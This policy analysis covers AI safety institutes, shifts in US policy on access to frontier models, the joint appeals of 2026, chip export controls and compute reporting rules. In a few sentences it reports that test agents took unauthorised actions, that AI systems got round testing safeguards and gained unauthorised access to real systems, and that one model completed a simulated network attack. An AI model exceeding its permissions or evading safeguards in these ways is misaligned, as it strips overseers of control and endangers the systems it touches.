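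The American institute changed more. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gained the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", an unusual task for a member of an international testing group. Although the United States had withdrawn from the joint tests, the center continued to test models at home. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, adding to earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

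### Money, staff and findings

The Star reports that the British institute has about 100 employees and £360 million ($480 million) in government funding, while the American centre will receive about $10 million this year. The British funding covers several years, but even if spread over five, it would come to $96 million a year, nearly ten times the American budget.

British testers also give up higher pay. Except for senior leaders, they can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Britain kept this costly commitment through the American reversal of 2025.

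However, Rachovitsa calls Britain's institute the only well-resourced one, so its budget is a poor guide to what Kenya or Canada would do. Australia is a more useful case. The British institute's chief technology officer visited Australian government leaders in 2025, and Australia opened an AI security centre in 2026. In the earlier worked example of sunk costs, an unreliable leader could deter newcomers, but Australia founded an institute after seeing the United States change course.

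The British institute's findings in 2026 show what partners would lose if it closed. In April Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. In August, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), the institute reported that agents running on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during its tests. The institute had found no resulting harm.

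Other governments could read these results without paying for them, which fits the earlier description of testing as a summed good. But the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so a small member of the Network may see little more than the public does.

### Did the partners follow Washington away from safety?

Governments talked less about safety in 2025. Kraus points out that the G7's statement on AI that June does not contain the word "safety", although the G7 had written a detailed code of conduct for AI developers two years earlier. The European Commission withdrew a draft law on liability for harm caused by AI, and Sweden's prime minister called for pausing the rollout of the EU's AI Act.

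Kraus considers the Trump administration a major cause. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign rules that harm American technology companies. Other leaders were already trying to calm disputes with him over trade and Ukraine, and may not have wanted another one about AI. The strongest evidence that a partner acted together with Washington is the joint proposal to rename the Network, because the two governments had to agree on it. Britain's refusal to sign the Paris summit's declaration that February is weaker evidence because it could have been a coincidence.

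The case for domestic politics rests mainly on France. In 2022 France proposed extending the draft AI Act to general-purpose models, but by late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In between, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and the French company Mistral had raised €105 million. Mistral co-founder Cédric O, a former minister from President Macron's party, warned that the Act could "kill Mistral". France changed its position a year before Trump's re-election, and it had also begun planning a summit about AI's opportunities before the American vote.

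For France, then, the dates rule out Trump as the original cause. Britain wanted both growth and good relations with Washington, and the evidence is not enough to separate the two motives. The summit declarations suggest that most other governments did not need American approval. More than 60 signed the Paris declaration in February 2025 after the United States had refused. A year later, at the New Delhi summit, more than 80 governments, this time including both the United States and China, signed a declaration on spreading the benefits of AI. It contained only voluntary initiatives, so a coalition could evidently regain the American signature by asking for very little.

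Partners changed their language more than their testing. The domestic politics of economic growth explain the change in language at least as well as American pressure does. Testing was easier to continue because it hardly interfered with growth. A small team of scientists checking downloadable models does not slow down a national AI company. The Commission gave up the liability law, which might have slowed such companies down.

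### Eighteen days without Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In 2025 the partners lost the leading state's participation but could still test its companies' models. In June 2026 they lost access to two of the most important of those models.

Early that month, after weeks of negotiations, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos, according to Chatham House. Days later, the Commerce Department issued a directive to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5" by foreign nationals, as quoted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The University of Surrey reports that the directive covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and that the company shut out everyone because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice.

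Until the order ended, no foreign institute could run a new experiment on either model. The British institute had attacked Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so it could analyse the data it had already collected but could not check whether a fix worked. It could still test other companies' models, since the order applied only to Anthropic. But access to those models was narrowing too. In late June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly because the American government had asked it to.

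The trusted partners that Washington exempted from the restrictions on 26 June were all American, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) and Chatham House. For several more days, foreign institutes that had tested such models for their governments had less access than the exempted American companies.

After Commerce lifted the directive, the British institute had Mythos 5 in time to report on it in August. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the model only in September, after months of talks. The directive can't explain all of that delay, since the EU had been negotiating for weeks before June, but it did cancel an offer the EU had already won.

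Chatham House argues that cutting off foreign institutes "weakens the evidence base" that governments would need in a shared AI crisis. The June episode only modestly supports this, since it delayed tests but did not prevent them, and the British institute later found one of the year's most worrying results. The episode may have done more damage to planning. A British parliamentary committee warned in July that foreign powers could remove access to key technologies, and Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) links this warning to the American restrictions.

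### What came of the G7's "trusted partners"

The leaders of the G7, seven large industrial democracies, met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June, while the directive was in force. They had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies. Chatham House mentions attempts at the summit to renegotiate a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models.

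The Évian summit seems to have produced no such scheme. Tanner and colleagues list talks on supply chains, incident sharing and AI infrastructure, and commitments to protect children online, but nothing that guarantees an ally access to a model. Access later returned through an American decision about one company, followed by separate negotiations with that company. A government that had relied on the Évian talks to protect its access would have been no better off in September.

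A week after Évian, with the directive still in force, the United States held a summit in Washington for Pax Silica, its initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare minerals. The United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting AI growth. Ten new partners joined the initiative, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan. They joined despite losing access to Mythos, and that loss perhaps made staying close to Washington seem more important.

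### Britain loses its early access, then gets it back

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute before launching it on 1 September. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before release. The institute could not subscribe afterwards, because Anthropic supplied the model only to approved partners. It did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release at around the same time.

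Later that month, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The White House wanted to make sure the systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the administration had dropped the request by 11 October.

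The Straits Times describes a White House request, while *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes an order and says it led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. But Butcher dates the order to September, and Anthropic launched the model on 1 September. The company has not explained its decision. Whatever the sequence, the White House interrupted Britain's access by asking, without needing a new law or an export directive, and this put the work of Europe's best-funded testers in doubt for a few weeks.

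Keegan McBride, of the Tony Blair Institute, said any British AI strategy that relied on the testing institute beyond the next two years was "unserious". He argued that the US government increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset, and may regard foreign testing as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, instead wanted governments to make independent testing compulsory. In August, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had declined to rule out such a law.

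A testing law would give Britain some power over models that companies want to sell there. It would not help much with a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic could keep out of Britain. Butcher writes that Britain got its access back because Narayan lobbied in private. A close ally with the world's best testers can win access that way, but Kenya would find it harder.

### Finland's call for control

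On 21 September, four days before Stan's report, Finland's president Alexander Stubb and Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a joint appeal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) prints the text and the first signatories, who asked for three things:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety procedures, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
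- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI systems cross agreed levels of capability.

At its launch, the appeal had been joined by 22 leaders, according to the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They were the president of the European Commission, both the president and prime minister of Finland, and one leader from each of 19 other countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc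 (2026) counted 21 in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The appeal was still open to new signatories.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and India did not sign. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* warns against treating a missing signature as opposition. That is fair, since Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Britain also had a reason for caution, because it was about to ask Washington to restore its testing access, or may already have been asking. This is at best a partial explanation, since France and Japan did not sign either.

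The signatories directed most of their demands at others. They called for mandatory testing, but no government promised to pass a law requiring it or pledged money for the proposed institution.

### The Paris declaration

On 9 November President Macron hosted about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, some in Paris and others by video, and several of them signed a declaration on AI safety and security. Early reports counted six governments and ten companies as signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the same early list, in which the governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It also listed nine companies: Anthropic,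 Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the Canadian list, was no longer included.

The wording also differs slightly. The Canadian version calls for quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the French host's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add "verification".

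*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak.

It contains one promise that outsiders can check. The signatories agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository of testing methods and results. If no repository exists by the end of 2027, they will have broken that promise. They also recognised that the Network could help make tests comparable, which gives the Network a role that does not depend on American participation.

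The promises on access are weaker. Developers agreed to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". Those arrangements had let Anthropic withhold Mythos 5.1 two months earlier, and the new wording would not have stopped it from doing so again. Developers did commit to mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training, but set no level of risk at which they would shut a model down.

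The table shows how the Network's founding members responded to the two appeals, according to the official list of launch signatories for the first and the Dutch government's list for the second.

| Network member | September call | November declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Signed | Did not sign |
| Britain | Did not sign | Signed |
| Canada | Signed | Signed |
| European Union | Commission president signed | Did not sign |
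| France | Did not sign | Signed |
| Japan | Did not sign | Signed |
| Kenya | Signed | Did not sign |
| Singapore | Signed | Did not sign |
| South Korea | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| United States | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Eight of the nine partners signed at least one appeal without the United States, but only Canada signed both. South Korea, whose institute had defended safety work most bluntly in 2025, signed neither. The split is probably less serious than it looks, because the governments in Paris cited the September call with approval. Still, the partners had two overlapping lists of signatories instead of one coalition with agreed members and duties.

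Smaller agreements may matter more in practice. On 12 November Britain and Norway agreed to explore sharing their AI testing methods and their knowledge of AI risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Norway was not a founding member of the Network, so the agreement could bring in a new partner. But the statement creates no legal obligations and makes the work depend on "available resources".

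### Did American volatility bring the partners together?

Chatham House predicted on 2 July that disruption would produce new coalitions, and two joint appeals and a bilateral statement followed within five months. The timing fits the prediction, but the stated reasons fit less well. The leaders who signed the September call wrote that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and they did not complain about American policy. Frightening test results could have prompted the same appeal even if the American government had been steady.

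The Paris signatories came a little closer to Chatham House's explanation when they asked for a "predictable" regulatory framework. But nine of the signatories were companies, and companies want predictable rules whatever Washington does.

China was also gathering partners. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Joining a new coalition can therefore bring a smaller state closer to another large state. That might give it access to Chinese models, but it would also leave it exposed to policy reversals in Beijing.

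### Which outcome occurred

All ten founding members, including the United States, were still on the British government's membership list in December 2025.

Britain kept up its work. It helped lead two joint tests that the United States missed, and its institute was still producing important findings in August 2026. However, the institute is a year older than the Network, and British ministers value it for national security. They would probably have funded it without an international commitment, so Britain's loyalty to the coalition is hard to measure. The other partners are a better test, but the best evidence about them is South Korea's and Singapore's work in 2025, which required little sacrifice.

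The Network lost some of its substance. Its members dropped "safety" from its name after first refusing to, and its largest member remained listed but did not take part in the work. The loss was limited because the Network had never required much of its members. It was set up to make testing methods comparable, and it was still doing that in 2025.

The partners have regrouped most fully where it took little effort. Britain replaced the United States as organiser, and the partners wrote new declarations without American help, but they did not replace American models. Mistral and Cohere, which both signed in Paris, could supply European and Canadian models for testing, though dangerous new abilities have tended to appear first in models from the leading American companies.

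## Chip export controls and compute reporting rules

The United States depends on its partners for some of the machines that make AI chips, just as they depend on it for AI models. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The Japanese companies Tokyo Electron, Canon and Nikon supply other equipment that chip factories need. So when the United States set out in October 2022 to keep China from making advanced chips, it needed the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales to China as well.

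### Dutch and Japanese limits on chip-making machines

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published it. The Netherlands and Japan then wrote their own rules. In March the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that national security required oversight of the technology "with the greatest of speed", as quoted in IET's *Netherlands to block chip exports to China*. Since 1 September 2023, exporters of the listed machines have needed a licence from the Dutch import and export office, according to Bird & Bird's *Dutch national additional export control measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). The regulation, which CSIS translated into English, lists machines by technology or performance. Japan's rules took effect in July 2023 and covered 23 types of equipment. Neither country's rules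 name China as the target.

The ministers' security argument was probably sincere, but security was not the only reason for the rules. Reuters' *Netherlands to expand export controls on semiconductor equipment* reports that the Dutch introduced them under American pressure.

ASML expected the rules to affect 10 to 15 per cent of its machine sales to China, or roughly €0.6 billion to €1 billion a year at 2023 levels. But Chinese factories rushed to buy the machines they could still get, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023. China still accounted for nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Tokyo Electron's dependence on China also grew, from about a quarter of its sales to more than 40 per cent in the year to March 2024. The Netherlands and Japan therefore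 gave up some growth in a growing market, which is easier for a government to defend than a visible loss.

ASML expects China's share of its sales to fall to around 20 per cent in 2026, but growth in sales to other customers has more than offset the decline. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports record third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion, driven by demand for AI, and a net profit of €5 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. The long-run damage could be greater. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that tighter limits would only make Chinese rivals build their own machines sooner. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible.

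Chinese retaliation is harder to attribute to the chip controls. Three days after the Dutch published their regulation, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, would need licences, but it applied this rule to every country. China has targeted Japan more directly. Chan and Yamaguchi (2026) report in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* that since 8 September 2026, Chinese importers of a Japanese chip-making chemical have had to pay deposits of up to 99.2 per cent. They trace the strained relations to November 2025, when Japan's prime minister suggested that Japanese forces might intervene if China attacked Taiwan. Japan would probably have faced some of this pressure even without chip controls.

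### Washington changes its mind about chips

While the partners limited sales of chipmaking machines, American policy on selling finished AI chips to China changed repeatedly. Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the American limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell it to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the administration promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

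After Trump met Xi in late 2025, he said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the much more powerful H200. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the Commerce Department began judging applications one by one in January 2026, with a 25 per cent tariff on chips that passed through the United States on their way to China. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing held up the imports. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the first deliveries arrived only in August, when each buyer had to keep most of its allowance outside mainland China. About 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong by November. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

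The rules for other countries also moved back and forth. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including the Netherlands and Japan, could buy chips almost freely, about 120 countries faced caps, and China and other states under American arms embargoes could buy none. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it. Some of the sorting returned in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes new licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, from which companies with American headquarters are largely exempt. A Malaysian data-centre firm would have planned for a cap in January 2025, no cap that summer and licences in November 2026.

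In July 2025, two months after the United States dropped its country tiers for AI chip exports, Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips. But Washington was pressing Malaysia to stop smuggling, so this was hardly a case of a smaller partner keeping a commitment after the leading state had dropped it.

### Did the two partners keep their controls?

The Netherlands and Japan kept their chip export controls and, for a time, tightened them. The Government of the Netherlands announced in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that more lithography machines would need a Dutch licence from 7 September 2024. Reuters reports a further expansion from 1 April 2025, which covered a "very limited" number of technologies and which ASML did not expect to affect its business. Japan added items to its controls in 2024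 and again in May 2025. Neither government appears to have loosened its rules since Washington began licensing the H20 and H200 chips.

The Dutch tightening is weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems. The Dutch government announced the expansion that took effect in April 2025 five days before Trump took office, so it was not responding to his reversals. The 2024 expansion covered machines that the United States had already begun to control through rules on foreign goods with American parts. It moved those licensing decisions from the US government to the Dutch government and may have changed little about what ASML could sell.

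It is also debatable whether selling H200s to China undid the basis for the partners' controls. The Netherlands and Japan had limited exports of chipmaking machines so that China could not make advanced AI chips, and Washington then agreed to sell China such chips. European governments refused to follow Reagan's pipeline sanctions in 1982 after a similar contradiction, in which the United States sold grain to the Soviet Union while asking them to restrict their own trade. But the Trump administration could argue that it wanted China to depend on American chips, which works only if China cannot make its own. By that reasoning, the Dutch and Japanese controls became more useful when the chip sales began. The United States kept its own limits on machines throughout, so the partners have not yet had to decide whether to keep theirs without it.

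Allies are more likely to face a demand for stricter controls. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan US bill introduced in April 2026, would give them 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chip-making machines in China. Otherwise, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their machines. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China. A fifth of ASML's latest quarterly sales, about €2.3 billion, is a rough upper limit on what it could lose each quarter.

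The bill's prospects changed from week to week. In July, members of Congress added it and two other measures on China to the annual defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed it on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Days later, another senator, Ruben Gallego, said that the chip bill was too broad and might slip into 2027 (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

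The Dutch have opposed the bill without threatening to drop their own controls. If it passes, they plan to consider countermeasures with the EU and to ask Washington not to enforce it, according to a Reuters report relayed by Chinese state media (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that in June Sjoerdsma signed the declaration that brought the Netherlands into Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, in the same week that he lobbied against the bill in Washington. The Dutch government seems to accept the purpose of the controls but object to losing the decision over them. It may also keep its controls because it knows how Congress would respond if it dropped them.

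### Nexperia: a partner acts and the leader makes a deal

In late 2025, within a day of a new American rule, the Netherlands took a much riskier step against Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company. Since 2019 Wingtech has owned Nexperia, a company in the Dutch city of Nijmegen that makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers buy in huge numbers. In December 2024 the United States had put Wingtech, but not Nexperia, on its Entity List of foreign firms that need a licence to receive American goods.

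On 29 September 2025 Commerce extended these restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one, so Nexperia would also need licences after a short grace period. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 law that lets the state secure essential goods in an emergency. His order left Wingtech as the owner but let him block decisions to move Nexperia's technology, equipment or production for a year. In early October other Nexperia managers asked an Amsterdam court to suspend the company's chief executive, Wingtech's founder. The court did so and put nearly all of Nexperia's shares under independent control.

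China responded on 4 October by barring Nexperia's Chinese plants from exporting. The company made most of its silicon wafers in Europe and sent them to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, for cutting and packaging. About 70 per cent of its shipments had come from that plant, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Carmakers on three continents warned of shortages, and Honda cut production. In late October Nexperia's Dutch management stopped sending wafers to Dongguan because the Chinese unit no longer followed its instructions.

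Trump and Xi settled part of the dispute when they met in South Korea on 30 October. The United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year from 10 November, and China agreed to allow chip exports again. *Nexperia's China Chip Shipments Resume Amid US-China Trade Truce* (Chaiyaporn, 2025) reported that by 2 November shipments were about to restart. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November and called the suspension a gesture of goodwill.

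The truce between Washington and Beijing did not reunite Nexperia with its Chinese units. The company lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries in the last quarter of 2025 and booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026) puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $389 million. That is roughly a quarter below the 2025 average of $510 million a quarter, when Nexperia still had the Chinese units for most of the year.

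Nexperia's Chinese side found other wafers. Its top executive said in August 2026 that it had gone from the cutoff to mass production in less than 11 months, according to *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in Chinese state media. TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026) reports that in November Nexperia's interim chief executive still thought the two halves could reunite. The American suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, extended it to 10 January 2027 in an official notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Companies with Chinese owners get two more months of relief but don't know what will happen after that.

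### What the Dutch did for their own reasons

Karremans denied that he had acted under American pressure. He said that Nexperia's chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. Nexperia's managers, who went to court separately, told the court that the chief executive had made the company order far more wafers than it needed from a Shanghai factory he owned. A government might well intervene on those grounds regardless of the American position, since a shortage of simple chips can stop European car plants. The managers also had their own jobs and company to protect.

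Court papers show that American policy mattered too. In June 2025, American officials told the Dutch foreign ministry that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to be exempt from the restrictions on Wingtech. The Dutch had been discussing safeguards with the company for months, but the minister did not use his emergency powers until the day after the American rule appeared.

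The events of November do not show whether Karremans acted only to satisfy Washington. He stopped nine days after Washington suspended its rule, as one would expect if that were his only motive, but Chinese exports had also resumed by then, which removed the emergency he had cited. The court kept the chief executive suspended, which fits the managers' complaint better than a wish to please the United States. Most likely, the Dutch had their own motive to restrain the owner, and the American rule determined when they acted and gave them a reason not to delay.

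The order of events is discouraging for a smaller partner. The United States could withdraw its rule in exchange for Chinese concessions on other goods, but the Netherlands could not make a similar trade, and Nexperia remained split a year later.

### How the American reporting threshold worked

Governments can also ask what companies do with chips they already have. Biden's October 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry. The order told companies to report planned and current training of very large models, how they protected the finished models from theft, and the results of safety tests.

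It had separate thresholds for models and for the computers that train them:

- 10²⁶ operations in total for training most models.
- 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, since these could be dangerous at a smaller size.
- 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster of linked computers in one data centre.

A cluster at the third threshold would need a million seconds, or nearly 12 days, to reach 10²⁶ operations at its theoretical top speed. Actual training reaches perhaps 40 per cent of that speed, so the run would take about a month. The cluster rule therefore let the government identify who could carry out a reportable run before anyone had done so.

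Developers can estimate their own total in advance. For most language models, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a piece of text about as long as a short word). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

The model that three governments chose for their first joint test in 2024 was therefore too small for the American reporting duty.

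In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not finalized the rule when, on 20 January 2025, Trump revoked the executive order that imposed the reporting duty. The duty had lasted less than 15 months.

### Similar duties elsewhere

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which includes Llama 3.1 405B. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, then test the model, reduce serious risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size. These duties began on 2 August 2025, more than six months after the American ones ended. The Commission could not impose fines until a year later, and the four months since then are too short to show how strictly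 it will enforce the rules. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU has delayed other parts of the Act. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply. It postponed those rules by 16 months, to December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to August 2028. It did not change the dates for the duties on the largest models.

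South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, one day after Trump revoked the American order. The law took effect a year later. Its detailed rules use the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations that Washington had abandoned, add further conditions, and require developers who meet them all to assess and manage risks and send the results to the science ministry. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year.

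Canada has no such law. Its AI bill had been in Parliament since 2022 and lapsed on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau resigned as party leader and suspended the session. The bill would have regulated "high-impact" systems and had no compute threshold, so it was only loosely comparable. It lapsed because of Canadian party politics, two weeks before Trump returned to office. The next government chose not to revive it, and its AI minister said he wanted to put less emphasis on regulation.

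Inside the United States, California partly filled the gap. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill in September 2024, while Biden's order was in force. A year later he signed a milder one, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They have to publish a safety plan and report critical incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. New York passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. The states kept the federal compute threshold and some of the safety duties, but neither requires a report on each training run. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

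The United States has begun to demand reports from abroad. According to Tang, the November 2026 rule requires data centres in third countries to identify their end users if they serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents this as closing a loophole in limits on shipping chips. The rule is meant to keep computing power from rivals, and it would not reveal whether an American developer is training something dangerous. But it does show that governments can make cloud companies identify their largest customers, which a compute-reporting coalition would also need.

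### Did statutes last longer?

| Rule | Legal form | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American reporting duty, 2023 | Presidential order | Revoked |
| American chip tiers, 2025 | Agency rule | Dropped before most of it applied, partly replaced in 2026 |
| American rule on subsidiaries, 2025 | Agency rule | Suspended after six weeks |
| Dutch and Japanese machine controls | Ministerial rules | In force and wider than in 2023 |
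| EU duties for the largest models | Statute | In force |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | Statute | Postponed before they applied |
| South Korean safety duties | Statute with a decree | In force, with no fines in the first year |
| Canadian AI bill | Never passed | Lapsed |
| California's SB 53 | State statute | In force |

Statutes lasted longer than American executive action. Trump revoked the reporting order with one signature, while the EU needed eight months and the consent of its parliament and member governments to change some dates. Less survived where partners had relied on shared intentions rather than law. Britain's government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models, but two years later a minister would go no further than declining to rule out a testing law.

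However, the Dutch and Japanese controls are evidence against any simple rule that legal form determines whether a commitment lasts. Ministers wrote them under existing powers and could have repealed them about as easily as Commerce suspended its rule on subsidiaries. They lasted because successive governments wanted them, feared the American reaction to repeal, or both. The informal understanding of January 2023 survived because each partner had turned it into a national rule with its own licensing office, so the partners didn't have to renew their agreement each year.

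Selection bias also makes statutes look better at protecting duties than they are. A duty becomes law only if a majority supports it, and the same majority will often protect it later. Canada's bill lacked enough support to become law, so a list of enacted laws would leave it out. A statute can also remain law while its duties weaken, as the European postponement and the South Korean fines both suggest. Statutes seem to protect a duty best once companies have started to comply. The EU's duties for large models had applied for months when the Commission proposed the Omnibus, which left them intact.

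### American trade pressure or lobbying at home

In August 2025 Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on exports of American chips to countries that regulated American technology companies, which gave the Europeans reason to worry about their digital rules. The Commission had said in July that it would not pause the AI Act, but in November it proposed the delay. Judging by the dates alone, the threat could explain the change.

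European companies had been asking for the same thing, though. In July 2025 more than 40 of them, including Airbus, Mistral and ASML, called for a two-year pause. The technical standards were also late, so many firms could not have known how to comply with the high-risk rules by August 2026.

The Commission's choice of which duties to postpone is the best evidence of its motive. American developers train most of the models above 10²⁵ operations, so a Commission that wanted to placate Washington would have postponed the duties on those models first. Instead, it postponed the high-risk rules, which burden thousands of European banks, employers and manufacturers. This favours the explanation that it was responding to home industry, but not decisively. The European companies had wanted the rules for large models delayed as well, and the high-risk rules were easier to postpone because they had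 not yet begun to apply.

Scott and Pan (2026), in *Allies and partners*, an Atlantic Council brief, also stress domestic motives. They argue that governments turned away from new regulation because they wanted AI to revive sluggish economies, and they cite the Omnibus as a sign that Europe was moving closer to the American approach. Later they list it among the results of Europe's wish to depend less on the United States, which stems partly from fear of an American "kill switch". A package with many supporters could reflect both aims, but then the delay cannot count as evidence that Europe followed Washington.

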